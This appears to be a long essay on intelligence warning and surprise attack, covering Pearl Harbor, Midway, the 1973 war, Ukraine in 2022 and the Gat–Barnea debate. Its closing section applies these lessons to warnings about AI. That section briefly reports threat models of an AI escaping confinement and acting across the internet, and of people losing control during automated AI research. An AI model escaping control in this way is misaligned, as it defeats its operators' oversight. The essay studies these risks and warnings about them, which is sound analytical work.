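In the summer of 1940 American analysts broke PURPLE, a Japanese diplomatic cipher, and from then on they could read much of what Tokyo told its ambassadors. The translations, code-named MAGIC, went daily to the White House and to the heads of the State, War and Navy departments. They showed that Japan was turning more hostile, especially after 26 November. But Tokyo did not tell its diplomats where the fleet was going. Parker (2013), in *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history for the US National Security Agency, found no Japanese naval or military information in the diplomatic messages.

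Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, did not receive the translations in the months before the attack. A Navy inquiry recorded in *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* that Washington instead sent him dispatches based on them. Admiral Harold Stark, the Chief of Naval Operations, sent the most important one on 27 November to Kimmel and to Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet in the Philippines. In the dispatch, the Chief of Naval Operations' *Exhibit No. 8 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Stark told both men to treat it as "a war warning" and to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days. He thought the likely targets were the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula to its south, or possibly Borneo. He was right about most of Japan's plan, but he did not mention Hawaii.

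The Navy was also listening to the Japanese fleet. Its analysts in Hawaii could not yet read messages in JN-25, but they could use traffic analysis to work out which ships and headquarters were exchanging messages. From July 1941 Joseph Rochefort, who ran the Hawaiian unit, gave Kimmel daily summaries that described task forces gathering for a campaign to the south. On 1 November the Japanese changed their call signs and stopped addressing units openly, and the analysts lost track of the First Air Fleet, the carrier force that would attack Hawaii. In late November the American listening station in the Philippines wrongly reported that the carriers were still near their home ports in Japan.

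The last clue came from radar. At 7.02 on the morning of the attack, two privates at the Opana station on Oahu picked up a large group of aircraft 137 miles to the north, according to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*. Four minutes later they reported it to the information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler was on his second day of training. Tyler assumed they had seen American B-17 bombers due from the mainland and told them not to worry. The attack began at 7.50.

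Between early September and 4 December, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages, in JN-25 and several lesser systems, but read almost none of them at the time. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) describes how the Japanese combined deception with codes, radio intelligence and tight security, and Parker mentions misleading broadcasts from Tokyo on 1 December. When American codebreakers went back to the intercepts in 1945 and 1946, they found that carrier crews had practised firing torpedoes at anchored warships, that the fleet had rehearsed refuelling at sea, and that three carriers were to carry extra fuel on deck. Parker concludes that anyone who had read these messages in time would have seen a strike force preparing to attack ships at some distant point.

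### Too much noise or no signal

In 1962 Wohlstetter tried to explain how the Americans could have so much information and still be completely surprised. She argued that the information was scattered among government agencies and that no one at the centre put it together. Evidence of a Japanese move south, or into Siberia, crowded out the rest. Bureaucratic procedure slowed some reports, and the need to protect the codebreaking kept others from commanders who might have used them. Officers also interpreted the reports they did receive to fit their expectations, as Tyler did with the radar contact. In the foreword to her book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". Wohlstetter conceded that the Americans had no date and no precise list of targets, but gave more weight to their failure to judge how desperate and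 daring the Japanese were.

Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, argued that none of the signals available in 1941 pointed to Hawaii. If so, noise was not the problem, because there was no warning of the attack for it to hide. Parker agrees about naval communications, and is certain that nothing officials had from that source indicated an attack on Pearl Harbor.

The main evidence against this view is dispatch 83, a diplomatic message of September 1941 in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which warships lay in each. The Americans translated it well before the attack. Robert Theobald, a retired admiral, later claimed that any military intelligence organisation would have recognised it as preparation for a surprise attack on the fleet. In *The Question of Sabotage*, William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker,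 replied that the American organisations had serious defects, which let the Japanese achieve surprise.

When the dispatch was sent, Japanese diplomats were also collecting information on American forces in Panama, Manila and the West Coast, and a list of berths would have been as useful to a saboteur as to a bomber pilot. The dispatch was therefore a less clear warning than it seems now, and Kahn is close to right about the target. At most one or two diplomatic messages pointed to Hawaii with any precision, and nobody sent them to Kimmel, who had the most reason to worry about them.

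Wohlstetter's view is more convincing than the rival one on the radar contact, a strong signal that an officer, Tyler, explained away. But even if he had read it correctly at once, the fleet would have had only about 44 minutes, which was enough to man the guns but not to take the battleships to sea.

Wohlstetter's argument would still apply if the Navy had read the missing messages. Parker reprints 72 naval messages that together reveal the strike force, about one in 370 of those the Navy intercepted, and he chose them knowing what had happened. An analyst in November 1941, with every message decoded, would have had to pick the same few out of thousands about repairs, fuel and ship movements, and then infer the objective from training exercises and refuelling drills. Some analysts might have managed it, but Wohlstetter's argument suggests that most would have concluded that the fleet was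 going south.

The messages went unread because the Navy had put its people elsewhere. It had 53 officer codebreakers in Washington, 12 in Hawaii and nine in the Philippines, and the Washington office spent most of its effort on the diplomatic traffic it could already read. Hawaii sent its intercepts to Washington by post. Parker blames shortages of money and staff as well as bad priorities, and more codebreakers and Japanese linguists would probably have helped. There is less reason to think that extra funding would have helped Israeli military intelligence in 2023. But the Navy would also have had to assign the new recruits to JN-25, and it moved its Hawaiian codebreakers onto that code only after the attack had shown what the messages probably contained.

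### The comparison with Midway

Levite (1987), in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprise*, compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, fought six months later, and argued that better intelligence explained the different outcomes. Both times, Japanese carriers crossed the Pacific to attack an American base, and Rochefort and Edwin Layton, the fleet's intelligence officer, advised the fleet's commander. But by the spring of 1942, Rochefort's unit could read a small part of JN-25.

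The unit produced an unusually precise warning. Its analysts worked out that Japan planned to attack a place it called AF, which they took to be Midway. As a check, the garrison at Midway announced over unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and the Japanese soon reported in code that AF was short of water. On 27 May Layton told Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, to expect air strikes on the morning of 4 June from the north-west, on a bearing of 325 degrees. Nimitz had just enough time to patch up a damaged carrier and place three carriers in ambush.

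The forecast did not convince everyone. According to Wirtz's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), the Army command on Oahu still expected an attack on Pearl Harbor, which it was responsible for defending, while the War Department worried about the West Coast. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, said afterwards that a Japanese unit giving Midway as its postal address had seemed "a little bit too thick", because it looked like a trick. Wirtz thinks Nimitz believed the forecast because he and his staff had made the effort to learn how the codebreakers reached their conclusions. Nimitz also hedged by keeping the carriers well placed to protect Pearl Harbor if Layton was wrong.

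Levite's evidence therefore supports both sides. The intelligence was far better than in December, but acting on it still required a commander willing to trust the people who had advised Kimmel.

Betts (1989) replied to Levite in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*. Betts's thesis concerns governments whose leaders have to accept that a war is about to start, so Midway is an awkward comparison, since the United States had by then been at war for six months. Nimitz needed to learn only where and when the enemy would strike, whereas Kimmel, before Pearl Harbor, also had to judge whether it would strike at all. Wirtz likewise thinks there was reason to expect intelligence to do better in wartime.

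On the other hand, Stark had already told Kimmel to expect war within days, so even in Hawaii the biggest unknown was where the attack would come. Levite has the stronger case on Pearl Harbor, but Betts has the stronger case on 1941 in the Soviet Union and 1973 in Israel, when Stalin and Israel's leaders doubted that there would be a war.

### Dahl's two conditions

Erik Dahl's 2013 book developed the comparison with Midway into a general theory that preventing an attack takes both precise, tactical warning and receptive leaders. Dahl thinks the usual problem is collection, since intelligence services tend to have general, strategic warnings but lack precise, tactical ones. He says Wohlstetter was wrong to blame noise for Pearl Harbor, because the Navy had not collected anything specific enough.

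In İÇAD's *Interview with Assoc. Prof. Erik J. Dahl* (2024), Dahl describes receptive leaders as those who understand what intelligence can do and work closely enough with their advisers to listen to them, roughly as Nimitz did. He does not treat receptivity as a matter of temperament.

Most earlier writers had studied failures, but Dahl compared failures with successes, starting with Pearl Harbor and Midway and adding nine more cases from the Korean War to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. He then turned to terrorism, where successes are easier to find. In 1993 Islamist extremists bombed the World Trade Center in New York. A few months later the same agencies that had failed to stop them broke up a plot to bomb the United Nations headquarters and two road tunnels into Manhattan. The FBI had an informant in the group and arrested the men as they mixed fuel and fertiliser. In *Preventing Terrorist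 Attacks*, a 2008 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Dahl uses the case to argue that governments can stop attacks without reorganising their intelligence services. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, examined 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets, and the 2013 book lists 227. He found that police stopped most plots through routine work or tips from the public.

This is a problem for anyone who explains surprise by disbelief alone, because a leader who believes that an attack is coming somewhere still has to choose what to protect. Parker finds that in late November 1941 Navy officials in Washington, Pearl Harbor and Manila all knew that war was imminent. Hart, whose area Stark had named, lost only two patrol aircraft and a gunboat in the opening attacks, though the surviving records do not show how far intelligence, as opposed to orders from Washington, explains where he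 had put his ships. Kimmel had the same dispatch and was watching the western Pacific.

The comparison is weaker evidence that precision matters more than receptivity. Midway and the New York arrests each came within months of a disaster, when leaders were unusually ready to listen. Dahl describes the first World Trade Center bombing as a "focusing event" that pushed law enforcement to look for similar groups and encouraged senior officials to pay attention to the findings, so receptivity seems to have produced some of the precise intelligence.

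Reviewers disagree about what Dahl's main comparison, between Pearl Harbor and Midway, shows. Herman Reinhold, a historian at the US Air Force Academy, reads Dahl as finding that Pearl Harbor involved both too little tactical intelligence and a poor response to what there was. A reviewer for Air University Press reads him as finding that the information was available before both battles and that the main difference was the decision-makers. Reinhold also thinks that the nine additional cases are thin. On the Yom Kippur War, Dahl asks only why American analysts missed the attack, which leaves out the Israeli leaders and officers, whose conduct is some of the best evidence for the opposing view.

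Dahl's definition of failure creates a deeper problem. Randy Burkett, a CIA historian who reviewed the book in 2017, notes that when policymakers reject a warning, Dahl attributes this to the warning's lack of clarity or precision. Dahl replies that a successful surprise does just as much harm whether or not the analysts were right, which is true but does not help decide who was at fault. If every rejected warning counts as too vague, no case could ever show leaders ignoring a clear one.

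In the 2024 interview, Dahl comes closer to the receptivity view. He called the Hamas attack of October 2023 a major intelligence failure and said that Israeli leaders had missed or disregarded many kinds of warning, some of them tactical. In his theory, preventing an attack requires both precise warning and receptive leaders. Israel had at least some precise warning, from the Jericho Walls plan and its lookouts' reports, but its leaders were not receptive to it.

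### What a record of disasters leaves out

Dahl's 2008 brief quotes what Wirtz has called the "first law of intelligence failure", that after a surprise attack somebody always finds the warning in the files. This would be true even if leaders were quite good at listening. As an invented example, suppose governments receive 20 sound warnings, act on 15 and ignore five. The 15 attackers see the defences and give up, and the other five attack. A historian who studies only the five attacks will find that leaders ignored a sound warning every time, although they acted on three quarters of all warnings.

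Nobody knows the real proportion of thwarted to successful attacks, but War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, introduced an interview with Betts by describing thwarted attacks as far more numerous. The bias toward successful attacks does not affect Betts's claim that disbelief is usually the reason surprise attacks succeed, because that claim is only about successful attacks. But it does undermine the broader claim that leaders generally disbelieve warnings, which examples of successful attacks alone cannot establish.

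Hindsight makes old reports look clearer than they were and encourages people to assume that a different decision would have worked. Dahl points out that investigators can identify missed opportunities after an attack but cannot tell whether taking them would have prevented it. Even if Tyler had raised the alarm or Kimmel had received dispatch 83, the Japanese might still have sunk much of the fleet.

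Successes are hard to study because intelligence services keep them quiet to protect their sources, while governments publicise those that suit them. In October 2005 the White House listed ten al-Qaeda plots that it said the authorities had disrupted since September 2001, but critics thought the list amounted to little. Dahl's own examples have the same weakness. The Lackawanna Six, a group of Yemeni-Americans who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp, were not plotting an attack when the authorities arrested them. He also concedes that the plots broken up in the years before his 2008 brief were not the work of al-Qaeda's "first team". Informants and tips may be very good at catching amateurs but less good against competent enemies, especially a navy.

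A more balanced collection, edited by Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, appeared in 2024. Its 16 short studies cover recent successes and failures, including a Russian cyber attack on Ukraine's power grid and the COVID-19 pandemic. The editors distinguish Type A failures, in which the intelligence service does not detect and report the threat, from Type B failures, in which policymakers do not act on the warning. In *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a review of the book for the CIA's journal, Proctor (2025) found that none of the cases contradicted Dahl and that they generally supported his emphasis on tactical warning and receptive leaders.

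One of the 16 cases suggests that Dahl undervalues strategic warning. General warnings about hostile purchases of companies led to a new legal framework, which the Norwegian authorities later used when they received specific warnings about the sale of the firm Bergen AS to a buyer connected to Russia. Without the general warnings, officials would have had no power to act on the specific ones.

The 16 studies cannot settle the larger dispute. They average 14 pages and rely on public sources, so they include little about what each service knew and when. Without that information, it is hard to tell a Type A failure from a Type B one.

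Ikani objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead uses a typology with a five-step scale. In a middling result, the warning reaches decision-makers late or short of detail, and political bias limits the response, but some action follows. Ikani applied the typology to British warnings about COVID-19, American warnings about Russian interference in the 2016 election and the European Union's warnings before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In all three cases, performance often varied considerably between analysis, communication and political reception.

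Pearl Harbor would also get a mixed score. American officials correctly judged that war was close but misjudged where it would begin. They communicated badly with Hawaii, though officials in Washington largely believed their intelligence. A mixed score is a fairer description than "failure", but it doesn't help decide which weakness to fix first.

### Ukraine in 2022

The American warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 allow a cleaner comparison than Midway does, because several governments heard them at about the same time. The warnings were public and detailed, yet the French and German governments did not believe them, so precision alone was evidently not enough to persuade a government.

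The French and Germans had reasons for doubt that did not depend on psychological bias. They remembered the mistaken intelligence on Iraq and that the fall of Kabul had surprised Washington only months before the invasion. A French insider quoted by Ikani said his side considered American intelligence "prone to political manipulation". A government that cannot inspect a source's evidence has to rely partly on the source's record, and in this case the record was misleading. Marshall had much the same kind of doubts about Midway, which were also reasonable but turned out to be wrong.

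The content of the warning also left room for disagreement. The Americans expected Vladimir Putin to decide at the last minute, so an official in Berlin could accept every report about Russian troops and still think Putin was bluffing to win concessions, as Stalin had thought Hitler was. Copies of a Russian order to attack might have changed some minds, but there would be no such order until Putin had decided.

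The invasion of Ukraine is a better test of what Dahl says about belief than of the rest of his theory. France and Germany were not the target, so disbelief harmed them less than it would have harmed a country under attack. In Washington both of Dahl's conditions held, and the invasion went ahead anyway, because the United States was not going to fight Russia to stop it. Reinhold raises a similar objection to one of Dahl's older cases. He doubts that President Lyndon Johnson could have prevented the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, however good the warning, because American forces were tied down in Vietnam.

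## The view that defences should not depend on warning

Roberta Wohlstetter ended her book on Pearl Harbor with advice to defence planners, most of which would hold even if she were wrong about signals and noise. She wrote that a government should be ready to use strategic warning but cannot rely on getting it, so its defences have to work without it. Because signs of a coming attack will almost always be ambiguous, planners should decide in advance on actions that make sense when nobody is sure what the signs mean. They should also expect many false alarms and be able to respond to each without committing either side to nuclear war.

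Wohlstetter was a researcher at RAND, an organisation that advised the US Air Force. Her husband, Albert, studied how American bombers and missiles could survive a Soviet first strike. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits the couple and their colleagues with introducing two practices that fit her advice. The first was basing missiles in "hardened" underground silos, a standing measure that protects them even if nobody foresees the attack. The second was the "fail-safe" rule for bombers, a triggered response. Crews take off on a doubtful alarm, fly towards the enemy, and turn back at an agreed point unless they receive a direct order to go on. A false alarm then wastes fuel and carries some risk of an accident.

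In passages from *Arms and Influence* reprinted on the blog Isegoria, Thomas Schelling notes that hardening and dispersing missiles competes for the same money as improving warning of an attack. If the missiles can survive only by launching within fifteen minutes, leaders with a doubtful warning must risk either starting a war by mistake or losing the missiles. If the missiles can survive the first blow, leaders can wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

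Missiles are an easy case, however, because a country can put them underground. It can't do the same with its towns, and its army can't be everywhere on the day of the attack.

### Thirteen attempts, thirteen surprises

Azar Gat, a professor of national security at Tel Aviv University, argues from history that surprise should be expected. *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, which he wrote in September 2024 for the Israeli research institute INSS, defines strategic surprise as surprise at the start of a war. Surprises in the middle of a war sometimes fail, because armies already fighting are on their guard. But Gat counts 13 attempts to open a war by surprise in the twentieth century, and says that all of them worked.

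His list begins with Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and includes Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1950 North Korea surprised South Korea, and China then surprised the UN forces there. Israel surprised Egypt in 1956 and 1967, China surprised India in 1962, and the Soviet Union surprised Czechoslovakia in 1968. The rest are the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980, Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Quillette's *Israel's Perfect Failure* (2025) makes the same claim about every attempt since 1939.

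Most of these attackers had to mass troops in plain view. Gat thinks victims still misjudge what they see because a military build-up usually has another plausible purpose, such as an exercise, a show for the public at home or a threat meant to win concessions. American satellites showed the whole Iraqi build-up in 1990, but Washington, Kuwait and Israeli military intelligence all believed Saddam Hussein was bluffing to get a disputed oil field.

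Gat also argues that rigid analysts and groupthink cannot explain the record, because victims differed in these respects but the outcome was always the same. This doesn't follow. A warning has to pass through many people, so a stubborn analyst may stop it in one case and a frightened general staff in another.

One objection to the list is that it may leave out failed attempts. Gat replies that historians know twentieth-century wars too well for failed attacks to have vanished from the record. That is a fair answer for attacks that were launched, but the list may be missing one of those too. On 3 December 1971 Pakistan bombed Indian airfields, hoping to do what Israel had done to Egypt in 1967. India expected an attack, had sheltered its aircraft and lost very few. Gat could say that this was not the start of the war, since Indian troops were already fighting in East Pakistan, but his list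 includes China's entry into the Korean War, which was then four months old.

The more serious objection is that an attacker who finds the victim ready can wait. Gat concedes that this happens but still calls the unbroken record of surprise among the attacks that did go ahead "mind-boggling". That record is much less surprising than he thinks. If attackers strike only when they believe the victim is unprepared, and are usually right, nearly every attack that goes ahead will achieve surprise, even if readiness has put off many others. Historians may not hear about the attacks that were put off, just as Israel did not notice at the time that Hamas had nearly attacked in 2022 and 2023.

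Attackers can also save a means of surprise until the stakes are high. Axelrod (1979) built a mathematical model of a state that has some means of surprise, such as a deception that it risks exposing by using. The state must decide whether to use it now or keep it for something more important. The model implies that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes are highest, since the opponent may have been holding the deception back until then. It also implies that better observation technology may increase the scope for surprise, so more satellites may not solve the problem.

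Gat's list therefore provides little evidence about how often readiness prevents war, but it does support the narrower claim that once an enemy has decided to attack, the victim will probably be surprised. The narrower claim is the important one for designing a defence, because the defence has to work when deterrence and warning have already failed.

Surprise is also a poor guide to who wins. Wyss (2024) cites James Wirtz's argument that a surprise attack can succeed militarily and still hasten the attacker's defeat, as Pearl Harbor did by mobilising the United States. Germany also lost to the Soviet Union, Argentina lost the Falklands, and Iraq held Kuwait for only about seven months, although Japan won the war it opened by surprise against Russia in 1904 and Israel won in 1967. A victim that survives the first attack often has time to recover, which is a good reason to spend money on surviving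 it.

### The extra tanks on the Golan

Gat's best example comes from the 1973 war. In the days before the attack, Israeli military intelligence still judged war unlikely, but the army sent its 7th Armoured Brigade to the Golan Heights, raising the number of tanks there from 77 to 177. According to Gat, this reinforcement and an earlier decision to move a reserve brigade's base forward saved the front.

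Even someone who did not expect war could see that the move made sense. Syrian forces were visibly in position to attack, whatever they intended. The Golan is also narrow and close to Israeli towns, whereas the army had room to retreat in the Sinai desert, facing Egypt. An officer who fully accepted the intelligence estimate could still conclude from the map that 77 tanks were too few if the estimate was wrong.

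Suppose moving the brigade costs C and would prevent a loss of L if war came, and the chance of war is p. Moving it makes sense whenever p × L is greater than C. If the loss prevented were 500 times the cost of the move (an invented figure), any chance of war above one in 500 would justify it. The intelligence estimate called the likelihood of war low, but a low likelihood could still be far higher than one in 500. The brigade was also a regular unit, so Israel could move it without calling reservists away from their jobs.

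The reinforcement still depended on intelligence. The army knew about the Syrian build-up because military intelligence had reported it, and Dayan had gone to the border and pressed for more forces. Worried people improvised the reinforcement as a hedge. Nobody had decided beforehand that a given number of Syrian tanks would mean sending a brigade north, and with a less worried defence minister the reinforcement might not have happened.

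Gat later qualified the claim that the tanks saved the Golan. Replying to a critic, he wrote that the heights would have fallen without the reinforcement, but that they would also have fallen without Ashraf Marwan's last-minute warning and the mobilisation of reserves that morning. The tanks made the late warning useful because they could hold on until the reservists arrived.

Israel moved the reserve brigade to the forward base during an alert in the spring of 1973, when it expected a war that did not come. Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026), by Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence officer, describes that mobilisation as a costly embarrassment that damaged the credibility of later warnings and made a second mobilisation within months intolerable. But the base was still there in October, so the false alarm that made Israeli leaders less willing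 to mobilise also left them better placed to fight.

### Plans that wait for certainty

Regan Copple concludes that war plans should not require unambiguous warning, although military planners often assume that any warning will be clear. Copple describes a meeting at which American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. After more than 90 minutes, every definition had met with objections, and the officers disagreed more strongly than when they started. Copple argues that commanders should instead act on ambiguous warning, judged from the enemy's posture and readiness to start a war.

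Israel's experience in 1973 shows how assuming there will be warning can undo a sound plan. The army expected 48 hours of clear notice, enough to call up the reserves and get them to the front. Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian airfields in particular, since Egypt's doctrine called for opening a war with a large bombing campaign, but Egypt had dropped that part of the doctrine. Two days before the attack, Egypt also announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Because Israel's plan required clear warning before anyone acted, Egypt only had to keep its intentions unclear for two more days.

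Copple makes a similar case about Pearl Harbor, arguing that the commanders had ample warning and waited for more. That is too harsh on Admiral Kimmel, who had almost nothing pointing to Hawaii. Her better evidence is that the US Navy had thought of this attack long before. In its war games, the team playing Japan opened with a carrier raid on Pearl Harbor. In December 1940, Rear Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district there, told his superiors that Japan's first blow would probably be an air strike on the base. The Navy could have prepared for that raid without any intelligence that it was coming.

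Grabo's *Strategic Warning* disputes the belief that evidence improves as an attack gets closer, which hopes for clear warning depend on. Attackers can often hide their final preparations, so the evidence may be no clearer in the last days than in the weeks before.

Copple says less about what commanders should do when a warning is ambiguous, which matters because such warnings are common. Egypt held exercises near the Suez Canal every year. Calling up Israel's reserves each time would have taken much of the workforce away from their jobs every autumn, but sending one regular brigade to the Golan would have been manageable.

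### The price of being ready

Constant readiness is too expensive for most countries, and Israel chose not to pay for it. In the state's first years Yigael Yadin, the army's chief of staff, opposed deep cuts to the defence budget. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, answered that Israel needed the money for development and should keep a small regular army, calling up a large reserve when intelligence warned of war. Avner Barnea, an intelligence scholar at the University of Haifa, tells this story in *Strategic Surprise* (2025), in a reply to Gat. He argues that giving up reliance on warning would mean a much larger standing army, at the expense of economic growth and civilian welfare.

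Gat answered that he had written the opposite. No country can stay on high alert indefinitely, he said, least of all Israel, which has several enemies and depends on reservists. He wants a minimum level of preparedness that would prevent total catastrophe in a surprise attack. This describes his article accurately, but he does not say how to set the minimum, which requires estimating what the enemy can do. By his own account, Israel misjudged Hamas's capabilities as well as its intentions in 2023, so a minimum based on its estimate would have been too low. His case is stronger for the Lebanese border, where Israel understood Hizballah's ability to invade fairly well but still kept too few troops because it trusted intelligence to give precise notice.

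Australia faces the same kind of cost. The Forge, an Australian defence website, quotes the government's statement that the country no longer has the "luxury" of a ten-year window of strategic warning. A country that expects ten years' notice can put off buying much of what it would need in a war. Once it stops expecting that notice, it has to start buying now, even though war is no more certain than before.

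Another objection is that planning for what an enemy could do exaggerates threats, because most enemies never do most of what they could. In Small Wars Journal, Nizamis blames this tendency for the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. In his view, the shock of 1973 taught Israel never again to disregard a major threat. That lesson led to the Begin Doctrine, a policy of striking dangerous weapons programmes before they mature, and later to a fixed belief that Iran was bent on destroying Israel. He argues that this belief led planners to expect that the regime would collapse quickly and the response would be manageable, and that neither happened.

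Nizamis calls his findings on 2026 provisional, and the case supports the objection only in part. On his account, the planners assumed the worst about Iran's intentions but were too optimistic about its capabilities, underestimating its missiles and its willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz. Someone who planned strictly by capability would have expected a harder fight and might have been less eager to start one. Preventive war also differs greatly from a hedge, which can be reversed. If Syria had not attacked in October 1973, Israel could have sent the 7th Brigade back to its base. Wohlstetter's advice fits this distinction. According to Zarate and Sokolski, she and her husband rejected preventive nuclear war as a counsel of despair and looked instead for ways to make American forces harder to destroy.

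Defensive measures can also frighten the other side into attacking, or give it a pretext. Stalin held his troops back for this reason in 1941. In Sinai, Israeli commanders had a warning of war on the day of the attack, but they moved their armour to its forward positions too late because they feared that Egypt would take the move for the start of an Israeli offensive. Their fear was reasonable, since Israeli analysts had just explained Syria's build-up as a response to the threat of an Israeli strike.

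The risk of provocation varies with the measure. Tanks near a border can attack as well as defend, whereas aircraft shelters, minefields and a dispersed fleet are hard to mistake for preparations to attack. A permanent measure also sends no new signal in a crisis, when a sudden movement would alarm the other side most. The fear of provocation is therefore a weaker argument against building defences in quiet years than against waiting until the last minute, where it is a good one.

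### Reforming intelligence instead

Barnea thinks Gat gives up on intelligence too easily. After the 1973 war an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser independent of the army. Yehoshafat Harkabi, the only person ever to hold such a post, resigned after a year, complaining that he lacked resources and the agencies' cooperation. In the early 2000s a parliamentary committee proposed an intelligence unit in the prime minister's office, and the government ignored it. Barnea contrasts this with the United States, which has carried out dozens of major intelligence reforms since 1947, and concludes that nobody knows how well a reformed Israeli service would have done.

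Barnea overstates how little Israel changed, since military intelligence did create its unit for challenging the consensus after 1973. The American comparison also supports his case less than he thinks, because American agencies missed the 1973 war too, and they failed to stop the attacks of September 2001 after half a century of the reforms he admires. Gat replied that no reform in any country had changed the record of surprise attacks. That is true of the attacks on his list, but the list leaves out attacks that never happened. The successes Barnea cites are real but differ from warnings of surprise attack. For example, the Mossad warned a year ahead that the Shah of Iran would fall, and Israel stockpiled oil. The Shah was not trying to deceive anyone about his own overthrow, and buying oil early was a cheap precaution that few people would oppose.

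Barnea's more useful proposal is that officials weigh a warning by placing the threat on a matrix of probability and impact, where impact means the damage that would follow if the estimate of probability were wrong. In the early hours of 7 October 2023, Israeli officers judged an attack from Gaza improbable and did not consider what would happen if they were mistaken. Barnea argues that if they had, they would have ordered an alert at dawn and sent more troops.

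Israel sent the extra tanks to the Golan on this reasoning, so Gat and Barnea disagree less than their exchange suggests. But the matrix works only if officials estimate the impact correctly, and Barnea allows that Israeli officers may have underestimated that as well. The result would also have been much the same every night, because an attack from Gaza was improbable on almost any date and would have been severe on all of them. Officers who applied the matrix consistently would have ended up with a permanent precaution, and would then have had to decide which precautions they could sustain. Soldiers can stand to at dawn every day for years, but reservists can't leave their jobs for that long.

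## How warnings about AI differ from warnings of an attack

Warnings about AI come in two kinds, and the history of surprise attacks applies differently to each. A rival warning is a warning that another state is close to an AI capability that would give it a decisive advantage. A safety warning is a warning that an AI system is itself dangerous, either because people could misuse it or because it could act against its operators' wishes. The system may belong to a rival or to a company in the country that receives the warning.

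Mitre (2025), a vice president of RAND, described two dangers to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. One was a sudden "wonder weapon", such as an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could win with the first strike. The other was an AI that escapes confinement and acts on its own across the internet. He urged the government to plan for a loss of control and for China getting ahead.

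People often confuse the two warnings because the same news can prompt both. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and people might lose control of the systems. A minister who worries mainly about a rival's lead will probably want to speed up AI development, while one more worried about losing control will want to slow it down.

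### Where each warning can break down

A warning about a foreign rival's AI starts with traces of its progress. Some of these are as hard to hide as tanks, because better chips and larger data centres take years to make and build. Software progress leaves much less evidence. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, so a rival could advance a long way without building anything visible to satellites.

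The people who need to know about a rival's progress may not hear of it even when it is visible, as American officials' surprise at DeepSeek's R1 model showed. If they do hear of it, they have to decide whether the rival's lead is decisive, and then whether to believe the news and pay for a response.

The evidence for a safety warning about AI consists of test results, records of what a system did, and incidents. Most of it is inside the companies that build the systems. Chan and colleagues note that companies use their newest systems internally first, and that existing reporting rules either do not cover this use adequately or do not specify what companies must report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent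 between March and August 2026.

A safety warning may also have to persuade two sets of leaders, the company's and the government's. An engineer who sees something alarming normally tells a manager, and the company's executives can act on the report or set it aside before any official hears of it. The report could also stop at the manager, just as Benjamin Siman-Tov's papers on the Egyptian exercise went no further than his superior in 1973.

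### Technical facts and political choices

Shapira summarises a distinction by Richard Betts that helps to show which historical cases are relevant. Some warnings concern a technical fact, and there the main difficulty is collection. Others concern a political choice that depends on circumstances, and there the main difficulty is analysis, which means judging what the other side will do. (Shapira dates the distinction to 1988 but lists no work by Betts from that year. The list does include an article on intelligence warning that Betts published in Parameters (1998), a US Army War College journal, so 1998 is probably the right date.)

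The strongest evidence that leaders disbelieve good warnings comes from warnings about an enemy's political choices. In 1941 and 1973 the victims could see the armies on their borders but misjudged what the enemy meant to do. Cynthia Grabo, whom Proctor quotes, thought warning had failed more often for lack of political perception than for lack of military evidence. Sometimes nobody has decided yet what to do. *On Warning*, an essay on the CIA's website, says that even the best intelligence service could hardly have predicted the fall of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, since the participants themselves might not have foreseen it.

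A warning about a rival's AI is mainly about a technical fact. A laboratory either has a model that can break into well-defended networks or it doesn't, and a spy or a good set of intercepts might settle the matter. The precedents are therefore mistakes about weapons. Langan Riekhof and Lin recall that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years before American intelligence expected it. In 2002 the American agencies erred in the other direction and judged that Iraq still had programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Neither mistake fits the pattern of 1941 or 1973, because leaders did not reject a correct estimate from their intelligence services. The finding about disbelief may not apply to such cases.

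That would be a good argument for spending more on collection, but collection has limits, because whether a capability is decisive depends partly on things that have not happened yet. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. A decade would then bring a century of progress at today's pace, and the submarines that carry part of America's nuclear deterrent might no longer be hard to find. Spies could not find out whether this will happen, because the rival's engineers don't know either.

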